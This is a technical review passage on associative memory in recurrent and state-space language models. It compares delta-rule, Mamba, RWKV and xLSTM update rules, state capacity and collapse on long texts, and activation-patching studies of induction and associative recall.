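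Schlag and colleagues compared addition with their delta rule on sequences in which keys recurred with new values and the model had to return the latest one. Addition failed, as expected, and the delta rule beat the other variants they tried. The delta rule also did better on Wikipedia text. In models of about 40 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 38.3 with addition, 35.5 with the delta rule and 34.1 for a transformer. When larger models carried their state from one stretch of text to the next without a reset, perplexity was 29.4 with the delta rule and over 260 with addition. The additive model had no decay either, which put it at a disadvantage in this last comparison.

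### Clearing, erasing and writing

The delta rule edits one key at a time, so it is slow to clear a state full of stale content when the subject changes. Mamba-2 has the opposite problem, because its retention factor weakens all pairs equally. Yang and colleagues put the two together in Gated DeltaNet, with α as the retention factor:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix. With α = 1 this is the delta rule, and with α near 0 the layer discards almost everything except the new pair. Even then, reading with the old key in the example returns 3, all of it from the second pair.

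To see what each part contributes, Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. They then hid one key and its value in a long filler text and tested whether the models could return the value.

| Hidden value and filler | Length in tokens | DeltaNet (no decay) | Mamba-2 (no erasing) | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repeated text | 8,000 | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
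| Number in essays | 4,000 | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random identifier in essays | 4,000 | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

Repeated filler gives a model little else to store, so Yang and colleagues attribute Mamba-2's drop there to decay. Essays contain much that a model might store, and they attribute DeltaNet's drop on those to its inability to remove irrelevant information from its state. The scores fit this account, but they are evidence only about behaviour, and 8,000 tokens is twice the length of the training texts. The differences were smaller on six retrieval tasks with real documents. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6, Mamba-2 29.8 and DeltaNet 26.2, compared with 37.0 for a transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to small models' tendency to repeat themselves, which has little to do with the update rule.

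Other architectures change the same few operations. Applied to the two pairs from the example, with decay switched off except where the table mentions it, they give these results:

| Update for the second pair | State afterwards | First key returns (2 is correct) | Second key returns (5 is correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.2 |
| xLSTM, both gates at 1 | (5, 4) | 3.13 | 3.88 |
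| Delta rule, β = 1 | (4.28, 3.04) | 4.28 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet, α = 0.5, β = 1 | (3.64, 3.52) | 3.64 | 5 |
| RWKV-7, erasing along (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, full erasing, half writing | (2.78, 1.04) | 2.78 | 2.5 |

The matrix memory that Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *xLSTM* shrinks the old state with a forget gate and adds the new outer product, scaled by an input gate. Unlike the delta rule, it does not subtract what the key already returns. The layer also keeps a running sum of the keys under the same gates, and divides each read by the match between that sum and the query, or by 1 if the match is smaller. In the example, this makes each read a weighted average of 2 and 5, so interference can still change the result but can no longer move it outside the range of the stored values.

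The input gate in xLSTM can be exponential, which lets the layer revise its memory by giving a new key-value pair much more weight than an old one. With an input gate of 20 for the second pair, the second key returns 4.91, but the first key returns 4.77, so the first value is almost lost. In behavioural tests by Beck and colleagues, xLSTM was better than the older LSTM at replacing a stored value when a closer match appeared, and at predicting rare words. These results don't show what the trained matrices contain.

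*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2025) generalizes the delta rule by giving each key channel its own retention factor and erasing strength, and by letting the layer erase along a different key from the one it writes under. The layer computes this removal key by multiplying each channel of the current key by a learned number, which ranges from about −5.3 to 9.4 in practice. A multiplier of zero on the second channel would turn (0.6, 0.8) into (1, 0) after normalization, and the layer would then erase the first pair while storing the second, as in the table. Someone tracing such a layer can therefore no longer infer from a new pair's key alone which old content was erased. The retention factors all lie between about 0.55 and 1, so the layer must use the erasing term to clear anything within one token.

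In Gated DeltaNet, β sets both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) splits β into an erase gate with one number per key channel and a write gate with one number per value channel. With full erasing and half writing, reading the second key returns 2.5, half the new value. The single gate at β = 0.5 returns 3.1 because half of the old 1.2 remains. The layer can also erase the content under a key and write nothing, which the single gate allows only if the new value is zero. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that, at 1.3 billion parameters, the new design had the best overall results in a comparison with Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and another delta-rule design. The advantage was clearest in retrieval from long texts, including a test with several competing keys, where interference should matter most.

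### Recall at matched state size

All these architectures differ in more than their update rule, so a comparison of whole models can't show which part improves recall. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, switched parts on and off one at a time. Their models had a single layer, about 29,000 parameters and a recurrent state of 1,024 numbers. Each read up to 32 key-value pairs and then filled in the values for queried keys. The best strategy that ignores which value belongs to which key scores about 0.07. These are the mean accuracies with 32 pairs:

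| Part | Architecture | Without the part | With the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Short convolution | Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| Erasing term | RWKV-7, no convolution | 0.390 | 0.653 |
| Erasing term | RWKV-7 with convolution | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Decay | DeltaNet, no convolution | 0.561 | 0.518 |

The convolution made by far the largest difference, although it adds nothing to the recurrent state. It brings together a key and the value that follows it at one position, so a single write can associate them. Erasing helped a good deal without the convolution but very little with it. Decay had no measurable effect over 20 runs (p = 0.86). Three early runs had suggested that it worsened performance by 0.32, and the paper's discussion still cites that figure although the results section withdraws it.

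Boesch and Wee also checked that the models used the pairs. When they reshuffled which value went with which key and scored the models against the old answers, accuracy fell to about chance.

Some of these gaps reflect how easily a model learns as much as what it can store. With a better learning rate, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution rose from 0.518 to 0.870, while Mamba-2 without the convolution stayed at 0.172. Boesch and Wee's own version of Mamba-2 also trains poorly; the official code scored 0.867 at the same state size and 0.955 after tuning, compared with 1.000 for a tuned Gated DeltaNet with the convolution. Boesch and Wee therefore reject any general claim that recurrences with an erasing term recall better than those without. When they widened the models from 32 to 128, every variant solved every setting.

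The more surprising result came from a task that looked easier. The models, now with two layers, had to store only four pairs, but distractor tokens separated the pairs from the query. Recurrent models scored at chance in all 45 runs, at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, while attention scored 100%. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because similar models had held 32 pairs. Decay would have made accuracy fall with distance, which it did not. Boesch and Wee conclude that the distractors overwrote the pairs because the models had never learned to keep distractors out of the state. Each training sequence had only one answer to predict, at the end, which gave the models little signal about what to store, even thousands of updates into training.

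They then varied the distance between pairs and query at random during training, so that the model also saw easy cases. The same architecture went from 2% to 100% in its best runs. With one query per sequence, seven of ten runs exceeded 80%, compared with none of five without the varied distances. With four queries, six of ten did, compared with one of ten. The paper's headline comparison, seven against one (p = 0.02), mixes these two conditions. Comparing only the four-query runs gives p = 0.06. Most of these models read the sequence in both directions, but a forward-only version, which is closer to an ordinary language model, succeeded in five of ten runs.

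Longer sequences needed a more careful schedule. At 512 tokens, training failed in all six runs when the distance increased at a fixed pace, and succeeded in all six when it increased only while accuracy held up. The failures therefore came from the training rather than from a limit of the memory, at least in these very small models on artificial tasks. The study is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

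### How well trained models fit the picture

The algebra is exact for any layer with a linear update of this kind, whatever the layer has learned. But a trained layer need not store facts in a form that a person would recognize, with a name as the key and an attribute as the value. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026) argue in *HiPPO Zoo* that Mamba and Mamba-2 recall information through selective updates without explicit key-value representations, which makes the memory hard to isolate. The recurrence receives vectors that already mix several tokens, so a "key" in the equations can stand for a phrase, a position or something with no name.

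Two of Boesch and Wee's results suggest that the update rule alone is not a reliable guide to a model's behaviour. In one version of the distractor task, later pairs reused the original keys, and the correct answer was the first value. A delta rule that writes at full strength would overwrite that value, yet some forward-only models learned the task, with accuracies of up to 84%. Boesch and Wee suggest that the first layer marks a key as already in use and the second layer then does not write, though they did not test this. All the successful models had two layers, so the memory that solved the task was not the matrix of any one layer. Boesch and Wee also tested language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they had converted from transformers. Models that learned to retrieve pairs of familiar tokens still scored at chance on tokens outside the range used in training, whereas a general-purpose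 associative memory would accept any key.

State size seems to matter in trained language models, as the associative-memory view predicts. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that recurrent models with a single vector as their state scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet on retrieval from real documents, and they attribute the gap to the smaller state. Their own architecture keeps a matrix state but applies a nonlinear function at every update, so the state is no longer a sum of stored pairs and this algebra can't decompose it. A 7-billion-parameter model combining this architecture with attention still had a perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than a Gated DeltaNet hybrid, with recurrent states a third of the size.

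Interference is hard to establish from a retrieval error alone. In Pitorro and Treviso's example, Mamba-2 returned the wrong one of two numbers. Overlapping keys would explain the error, but so would a poor query or a failure to bind the right number. Measuring the overlap between the two keys in the relevant heads could help separate these explanations. An intervention would give stronger evidence. One could subtract one pair's outer product from the state, at the strength that remains after decay, and add the outer product of the same key with a different value. If the head works as a memory for that pair, the model's answer for that key should change to the new value, while its answers for orthogonal keys should stay the same.

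## Forgetting, effective reach and state collapse

Researchers often say that a recurrent model "forgot" when it can't repeat something from earlier in a text, but they use the word for several different failures. Decay is the shrinking of old state entries as they are multiplied by successive retention factors. Effective reach is the distance over which a token can still noticeably change the output, which depends on decay, how strongly the token is written to the state, and how the state is read out. Capacity is the amount of information the state can hold at once. State collapse is a failure on texts longer than those used in training, which researchers trace to abnormal behaviour of the recurrent state.

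A model can have one of these problems without the others. A head with a retention factor of 1 does not decay its entries, but its capacity is still finite. A head with a factor of 0.5 keeps about 0.1% of an entry after ten tokens, so its reach is short however large its state is.

### How many texts a state can tell apart

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive a limit on capacity by counting. A model reads a text, then a marker that tells it to copy, and must reproduce the text. Once it reaches the marker, all it retains of the text is in its state. A state of b bits has 2^b possible settings, and a model that always picks the most probable token produces one fixed output from each. It can therefore copy at most 2^b texts correctly. With a vocabulary of D tokens there are D^L texts of length L, so on random texts

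accuracy ≤ 2^b / D^L

For example, a 3-bit state has 8 settings, and a four-letter alphabet gives 16 two-letter texts, so the model can copy at most half of them. The argument holds regardless of the model's weights or how much it computes per token.

According to Menezes and Kyrillidis, a layer of Mamba-2 1.3B has 64 heads, each with a state of 64 × 128 numbers. The layer's 524,288 numbers take up 2.1 MB at 32-bit precision, or about 16.8 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so under the bound the layer can store at most about 1.07 million random tokens. Beyond that, each additional token divides the best possible accuracy by 50,000.

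Trained models fail much sooner. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models two copies of a string followed by its first word, and scored whether they completed a third copy without error. When the strings were web text with the words shuffled, the largest original Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored zero at a length of 300 tokens. The original Mamba has a smaller state, but the same calculation still gives a limit of about 168,000 tokens for one of its layers, so the model failed at less than 0.2% of that limit.

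The model's learned procedure for writing to and reading from its state fails first. Jelassi and colleagues note that a model with enough bits to store a text may still not learn to store it. The bound assumes that every setting of the bits can stand for a different text. A Mamba-2 head instead adds values under keys of 128 numbers, so the keys start to interfere with each other long before the bits run out.

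Their experiments on small models trained from scratch also suggest that the failures come from what the models learn. A Mamba model trained on strings of up to 50 letters eventually copied them perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Fifty random letters contain only about 235 bits, so the state was nowhere near full. In another task, the model had to find a short sequence in a longer string and return what followed it. Recurrent models did poorly beyond their training length of 30 tokens when the sequence to look for came after the string. Length alone didn't cause this, because the same models handled longer strings perfectly when the sequence came first, which let them ignore everything that didn't match.

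### How much of the state a model uses

GHOST, by Menezes and Kyrillidis, is a method for finding parts of the Mamba-2 state that a model can do without. It scores each of the 128 state dimensions by multiplying the squared values stored there by the squared values of C used to read them, and summing the products over sample texts. A dimension scores low if the inputs rarely fill it or the output rarely uses it.

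In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removing the lowest-scoring half raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 13.17 to 14.23. Removing 70% raised it to 16.16, and removing 90% raised it to 25.07. Removing half had a larger effect in smaller models, raising perplexity by 12% at 130 million parameters compared with 6% at 2.7 billion.

Removing a random half of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's state gave 17.77, and removing the half with the smallest weights gave an even worse 29.34. The size of the weights that write and read a state dimension is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it, so finding the important parts of the state requires running the model on text.

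These tests used at most 2,048 tokens. A dimension that matters only for recalling something 8,000 tokens back would appear unimportant in them, so GHOST does not measure how much the state could hold. It does suggest that much of the state contributes little to predicting ordinary text of this length.

### Why a large state may never learn to forget

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that such spare room in the state causes failures on long texts. A model whose state can hold everything in a training text can predict well without learning to discard anything. On a longer text, it keeps adding information until old content interferes with new.

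The study tested the published Mamba-2 models, which it describes as trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. Prediction error rose steeply on much longer texts, and more steeply in larger models. In another test, the models had to retrieve a five-digit passkey hidden in repetitive filler. All but the smallest model retrieved it almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens and did poorly or failed completely beyond 16,000. These failures occurred even when the passkey was close to the question, which decay can't easily explain because it weakens old tokens more than recent ones.

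The retention factors were consistent with this. In layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. A head that kept 99.7% every 8,000 tokens would keep about 69% after a million.

If old content is the problem, forcing the model to forget should help. Chen and colleagues tried this in two ways without retraining:

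- They multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. The first multiplier alone reduces an old entry to 45% after 8,000 tokens and to 4% after 32,000.
- They simulated a sliding window by taking the current state and subtracting the state from r tokens earlier, after shrinking it by the decay since then. What is left is exactly what the layer wrote during the last r tokens.

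Both methods reduced the rise in prediction error, although the first made predictions on short texts worse. The sliding window is the cleaner evidence because it changes only which tokens remain in the state. A third method, which multiplies every step size by a constant below 1, also reduced the error, even though it makes a layer forget less as well as write less. Over-retention therefore can't be the whole explanation unless the weaker writing was what helped. On the passkey test, however, Chen and colleagues tried a range of such constants and got almost no correct answers at any length.

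On a prompt made only of line breaks, the mean and variance of some heads' states changed sharply beyond the training length. In one head at 20,000 tokens, a few channels had extreme values while most stayed fairly stable. The inputs to the short convolution were much steadier than the states. "Collapse" therefore describes the model's performance, since some of the values in its state explode.

Chen and colleagues trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on 512-token sequences and tested it during training to find out when the problem arises. Early in training, the model could retrieve passkeys from texts longer than 512 tokens. With more training, it got better within 512 tokens and worse beyond that length. They compare this to overfitting. The training loss covers only the first 512 tokens, so it doesn't penalize a model for keeping too much information.

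Longer training texts should then force the model to forget, and a larger state should need longer ones. Chen and colleagues trained models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss on million-token prompts never exceeded twice its highest loss within the training length. The shortest training length that achieved this grew linearly with the size of the state:

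T_forget = 5.172 N − 4.469

The paper gives no units with the formula, but its figures fit if N is the number of state entries in millions and T is in thousands of tokens. A second curve gives the longest text from which a model could retrieve a passkey with over 95% accuracy:

T_recall = 4.756 (1.365^N − 1) − 0.742

| Model | State entries | Training length needed to learn forgetting | Longest accurate passkey recall |
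|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 2.4 million | about 8,000 tokens | about 4,500 tokens |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | about 20,000 | about 16,000 |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | about 62,000 | about 258,000 |

The last two columns are calculated from the curves. By this estimate, the published 370-million-parameter model would have needed training texts nearly eight times as long. After further training on longer texts, it retrieved passkeys almost perfectly at 256,000 tokens.

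The linear relation makes sense if a model starts to discard content only when its state is full. The exponential one is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that repetitive filler adds almost no information, so a longer text need not fill the state any further. But a five-digit number takes only 17 bits at any distance, so counting possible states does not explain why recall ends at a particular length. The exponential curve has three constants and was fitted to at most six model sizes. The linear fit gives a negative training length for the smallest state, which has 0.8 million entries. For the 780-million-parameter model it gives about 95,000 tokens, but that model still generalized poorly at training lengths below 128,000, and Chen and colleagues lacked the computing power to go further.

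Their main proposed remedy is training on longer texts. They also started each training sequence from the final state of the previous one, so that the model began with a state that already had content. Most of the long sequences were separate documents joined by an end-of-text marker. The models may therefore have partly learned to clear the state at the marker, and these experiments don't rule that out.

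Results from other architectures only partly fit this explanation. The original Mamba failed at passkey retrieval in much the same way as Mamba-2, while RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 failed less severely, perhaps because their states are smaller. On the line-break prompt, however, RWKV-6 and another recurrent model, HGRN-2, deteriorated well before their training length. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because the training data had too few long-range dependencies.

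### Effective reach and the training length

In *DeciMamba*, Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024) concluded nearly the opposite about the original Mamba. On long texts, they concluded, the layers that should connect distant tokens lose information from the beginning.

To measure reach, one can take the last row of the implicit attention matrix, ignore the signs, rescale the weights to sum to 1, and use them to average the distances to the tokens. If the weights are −2, 1 and 1 on tokens 10, 5 and 0 positions back, the average distance is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25. In language models of 80 million parameters, this distance kept growing as the text got longer than the training texts, but much more slowly than the text did, so the share of the text that the models used fell sharply. As with the matrix itself, a large weight need not mean a large effect on the answer.

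They identify decay as the cause. The fraction of an old entry that survives a stretch of text is exp(A × the sum of the step sizes). With A = −1 and an average step size of 0.001, 14% survives 2,000 tokens, but only about a ten-millionth survives 16,000. A retention factor that works well at the training length can be useless at eight times that length. *LongMamba* (2025) describes the same effect in individual channels, where those that reach across the whole training length do not reach across 16,000 tokens.

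Ben-Kish and colleagues examined a Mamba-130m model trained to find passkeys in texts of 2,000 tokens. Most of its layers worked locally, so fast decay suited them. They report that in layers 16 and 17, which had the longest reach, the sum of step sizes grew exponentially with text length. If the average step size had stayed the same, the sum would have grown only linearly, so the step sizes must have risen. The step sizes in layer 16 also marked where the passkey was, but they became noisy beyond about 10,000 tokens. Bad inputs from lower layers may therefore cause some of the excess decay.

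DeciMamba extends Mamba's effective reach by dropping tokens. In the layers with the longest reach, it keeps only the tokens with the largest average step sizes in the recurrence. Information from the beginning of the text is then multiplied by fewer retention factors before it reaches the end. On the passkey task, this extended the range of Mamba-130m from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. In another test, models trained to pick the right document out of 11 had to choose among more. Token dropping raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.3% with 20 documents, from 5.7% to 37.0% with 100, and from 0.3% to 5.3% with 160. When applied to existing models without retraining, the method usually helped, but performance still fell as texts got longer.

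DeciMamba drops tokens, which reduces decay but also keeps the dropped tokens from writing to the state. Dropping tokens should therefore also help a model whose state is too full, so DeciMamba's success does not show that decay was the problem.

### Recency and over-smoothing

Another line of work describes a trade-off between recency bias, where decay lets recent tokens dominate the output, and over-smoothing, where the representations of different tokens become too similar to tell apart. A one-number state with the update h_t = (1 − g) h_(t−1) + g x_t illustrates both. With g = 0.5, almost nothing is left of an input after ten tokens. With g = 0.01, about 90% of its contribution is left, but the state is an average over a long stretch of text. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the state swings between about 0.33 and −0.33 when g = 0.5, but only between about 0.005 and −0.005 when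 g = 0.01, which makes neighbouring positions look almost the same.

Peihao Wang and others (2025) attribute over-smoothing to the decay term. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from their own case, in which a preference for recent tokens would be useful but leftovers from old tokens interfere.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, tested what happens when decay is suppressed. They built a version of Mamba-2 that adjusts its own step sizes for this purpose. They measured perplexity on Lambada, a set of narrative passages, and accuracy on LongBench, a collection of question-answering, summarization and other tasks with long inputs:

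| Model | Average perplexity, 2,000 tokens and up | LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 6,606 | 7.1 |
| Mamba-2 with the *LongMamba* method | 13.72 | 13.73 |
| Mamba-2 with decay suppressed | 13.00 | 9.57 |

Suppressing decay gave the best perplexity but improved task scores less than half as much as the *LongMamba* method did. Good perplexity on a long text is therefore weak evidence that a model can use distant parts of the text, since most words are predictable from the nearby context.

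Wang and colleagues blame the fixed size of the state. Like Jelassi and colleagues, they argue that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so beyond some length different texts must lead to states too similar for the model to distinguish. This argument holds for any fixed-size state with limited precision, but it can't explain this comparison, because both modified models have states of the same size. Their solution adds a separate store of paragraph summaries that the model can search.

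It is also unclear from their figures where collapse begins. The perplexity of unmodified Mamba-2 rose from 13 at 2,000 tokens to 266 at 4,000. This is hard to reconcile with the training length of 8,000 tokens that Chen and colleagues give for the published models.

### Too much forgetting or too little

| Work | Models | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Published Mamba-2 models | Retention in individual heads; passkey recall at every depth | Some heads keep nearly everything, and even recent passkeys are lost |
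| Ben-Kish and colleagues | Original Mamba, trained on passkeys or on Wikipedia text | Weights and summed step sizes, averaged over channels | Long-range layers lose the beginning of the text |
| *LongMamba* | Mamba channels at 16,000 tokens | Reach of each channel | Channels that cover the training length don't cover longer texts |
| Wang and colleagues | Mamba-2 with decay suppressed | Perplexity and task accuracy | Perplexity recovers much more than accuracy |

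Both diagnoses can be true of the same network, because an average over channels can show strong decay while a few heads keep almost everything. The two groups also studied different failures, one the loss of a distant token and the other the loss of a recent one. The difference between Mamba and Mamba-2 is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues saw similar passkey failures in both. Training may matter more, because a model trained to find passkeys can lower its loss by ignoring filler, whereas one trained only to predict text has to predict the filler too.

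Testing recall with the answer at different positions can separate the two explanations. If decay causes the failures, a model should still recall a passkey near the end of a long text. The published models' results on this test support Chen and colleagues' explanation. However, the sliding window that reduces the interference also removes everything older than the window, so it can't help a model recall facts from earlier in the text.

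### Serial position

People recalling a list tend to remember the first items (primacy) and the last ones (recency) best. Decay can weight recent tokens more heavily than early ones, but never the reverse.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) compared four transformers with three recurrent models: Mamba-130m, Falcon-Mamba 7B and RecurrentGemma 9B, which also has some local attention. Each prompt repeated one token several times, with random tokens in between, and ended with that same token. They measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the repeated token. Averaging over about 5,000 random prompts removed the influence of particular words, so any remaining differences came from position.

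All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed the repeated one, a pattern typical of induction. But the position they favoured varied by model, with no consistent difference between transformers and recurrent models. Mistral, a transformer, preferred late repetitions, Falcon-Mamba preferred early ones, and RecurrentGemma favoured both early and late ones. Decay can't produce Falcon-Mamba's preference for early repetitions.

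A second test placed five short episodes about 200 tokens apart. Each episode had its own cue and target, with the same token between them in every episode. The prompt ended with one of the cues followed by the shared token. The transformers and RecurrentGemma gave the right target the highest probability in most positions. The two Mamba models were less reliable, especially when the episode was near the end, where decay should have done the least damage. However, the paper's abstract describes retrieval as weakest for episodes in the middle. The prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long, so these are biases within the normal working range rather than signs of collapse.

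Bajaj and colleagues also zeroed the channels in the recurrent models that a gradient-based estimate ranked as most important for this kind of recall. Removing the top 5% lowered the recall signal by 98% in Mamba-130m and 93% in Falcon-Mamba, compared with 6% and 11% for random channels. The difference was smaller in RecurrentGemma, 68% against 43%. Removing only 1% gave erratic results, and in Mamba-130m removing a random 1% nearly doubled the signal. The percentages are averages over all positions, so they show which channels support recall but not why Falcon-Mamba recalls early tokens best.

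## Induction and associative recall

The induction-like preference that Bajaj and colleagues measured is a fact about the models' output, and more than one internal process could produce it. Researchers separate these processes with associative recall, the task of returning the value that accompanied a given key earlier in the text. In the string

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

the letters are keys and the digits are values, so the correct next token is 3.

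### Two ways to find the value

The standard solution in a transformer is a pair of attention heads that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 and that Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) summarize in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the residual stream at 3 records that the previous token was C. The induction head, in a later layer, computes a query at the final C and compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens. Because of that record, the key at 3 matches best, so the head copies 3 into the residual stream at the final C.

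In general, induction is recall in two stages. The model first binds a key to its value at an intermediate position, and later uses the query to look up the pair. In a transformer's induction circuit, the intermediate position is the value token.

In direct retrieval, one layer writes the answer at the query position, and the residual stream at the value token does not hold the key-value pair. For example, a recurrent layer would read the whole string, update its state at each token, and output 3 at the final C. The residual stream at 3 would encode the digit but not the C before it. This definition rules out one location for the pair but doesn't specify how the layer matches C with 3.

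Accuracy can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because both return 3. In ordinary text, a model may give the right answer without any recall, if that answer is likely regardless of what came before.

### Corrupting the key and restoring it

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues used activation patching to tell the mechanisms apart. They trained two-layer models of seven architectures from scratch on 100,032 strings. Each string had 32 key-value pairs, a divider token and one query. Keys and values came from separate sets totalling 8,192 tokens. Model widths ranged from 16 to 256, and they kept the best learning rate for each width.

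In the example, the corrupted run would replace the first C with another letter, say K, so that nothing in the text links C to 3. Arora and colleagues then restored a single vector from the original run, at the point where the residual stream enters the second layer, and measured the probability of the correct answer. What a recovery means depends on the position of the restored vector:

- If restoring the first C (the key) brings the answer back, the second layer does the retrieval.
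- If restoring 3 (the value) does, the first layer had already moved information about the key to the value, as in induction.
- If restoring the final C (the query) does, the first layer had already retrieved the answer.

These are the probabilities of the correct answer, in percent, at a width of 256:

| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Key restored | Value restored | Query restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
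| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Guessing at random among the 32 values would give about 3%. Based, which alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers, did slightly better at a width of 128, with 98.9%. BaseConv and H3 barely learned the task, so there was little mechanism to find in them.

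Among the models that learned the task, recovery is almost all-or-nothing. Attention and Based recover completely when the value is restored, which is the signature of induction. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recover only when the query is restored, so their first layer had already found the answer. The one exception is a Mamba model of width 32, which recovers when the key is restored (70.9%, against 74.4% originally), so its second layer found the answer.

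One-layer Attention and Based models failed at the task, as expected if they need one layer for each stage. One-layer Mamba answered 96.25% correctly at a width of 256, compared with 91.25% for two-layer Mamba. Mamba therefore looked like a clear case of direct retrieval.

### What the short convolution carries

That label doesn't describe what happens inside the one layer. Mamba's first layer can use the preceding C in what it writes at 3 only if the short convolution has carried C forward to that position.

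Arora and colleagues shortened the filter to test this. Mamba learned the task with a filter of two or more tokens, but scored close to zero with no filter or with a one-token filter, which mixes no tokens together. Based also failed when its filter covered fewer than two tokens, or when a convolution spanning the whole text replaced the short one.

They then repeated the patching experiment inside the layers, again corrupting the key but this time restoring the convolution's output at a single position. In nine of the ten trained Mamba models that had performed well enough to analyse, restoring the first layer's convolution output at the next key (F in the example) brought back the answer. In the tenth, of width 32, the second layer's convolution carried the key to the value.

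The position F makes sense because the four-token filter at F covers 2, C, 3 and F. Each channel has its own filter weights, so some channels can hold the token from two places back and others the token from one place back. If the layer computes its B vector from the first group and its input x from the second, the state update stores 3 under C. At the final C, the readout vector, which depends on the current token, matches the stored key and retrieves 3. The architecture allows this mechanism, but the trained weights may not work in exactly this way.

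The first experiment did not detect this because it restored the residual stream between the layers. By then the first layer had already stored the pair in its recurrent state, so no later layer had to read it at the value token. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, with the convolution binding the pair and the recurrence retrieving it.

The evidence has two gaps. First, the experiment corrupts only keys, so it shows that information about the key passes through the next position, but not that the value joins it there. Second, a two-token filter at the next key, F, covers only F and the value 3, so it can't bring the key C there within one layer. The models that succeeded with such a filter must have bound the pair somewhere else, most likely at 3. The patching inside the layers can't confirm this because it compared widths and learning rates, not filter lengths.

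### Pairs that are not neighbours

In the standard task, the value always immediately follows its key, which suits a short filter. In language, the distance between them can vary. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the model has to connect John with chicken across "had", which could be replaced by a longer phrase.

They designed a second task, Associative Treecall, to capture this. A random grammar generates each text as a tree of phrases. The last token of a phrase is the parent of the phrase's other parts, and the model must return the parent of a given token. Suppose the phrase *a d e b c* consists of *a*, the smaller phrase *d e b*, and *c*. The parent of *a* is *c*, four tokens later, while the parent of *d* is *b*, two tokens later. No fixed offset works for both, and at *c* the four-token filter doesn't reach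 back to *a*.

Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on this task at every width. Patching between the layers divided the architectures much as before, though less sharply. Attention, Based and, this time, BaseConv recovered mostly at the value, and the others at the key or the query. Corrupting the key did less damage than in the first task, because the grammar makes some pairs more common than others and a model can learn to guess them.

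When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, Mamba still answered 93.4% of queries correctly on this task at a width of 256, slightly more than Based with 92.2%. This was surprising because the same change had left Mamba unable to learn the ordinary recall task. Restoring the value token between the layers now brought back most of the performance. Without a convolution, only the recurrence can move information between tokens, so the first layer's recurrence must have carried the key to the value, and the second layer then retrieved the pair. Transformers use the same two-layer arrangement with different components.

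It is unclear why Mamba finds this solution on trees but not on simple pairs, where it should be at least as easy to implement. The tasks differ in more than the distance between key and value. Treecall uses 20 different tokens instead of 8,192, and its predictable pairs may give a model something to improve on early in training.

### One name for several circuits

| Model and task | Where key and value meet | What brings them together | What retrieves the value |
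|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, either task | Value token | Attention in the first layer | Attention in the second layer |
| Based, adjacent pairs | Value token | Short convolution in the first layer | Linear attention in the second layer |
| Mamba, adjacent pairs | Next key, in most models | Short convolution | Recurrence in the same layer |
| Mamba without convolution, trees | Value token | Recurrence in the first layer | Recurrence in the second layer |

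"Induction" covers all four rows only if it refers to the two stages and not to the position, the component or the number of layers. Even in that sense, the term excludes recall that doesn't bind pairs in advance. A model could, for example, store every token with its position, find the position of C when the query arrives, and then fetch the token at the next position.

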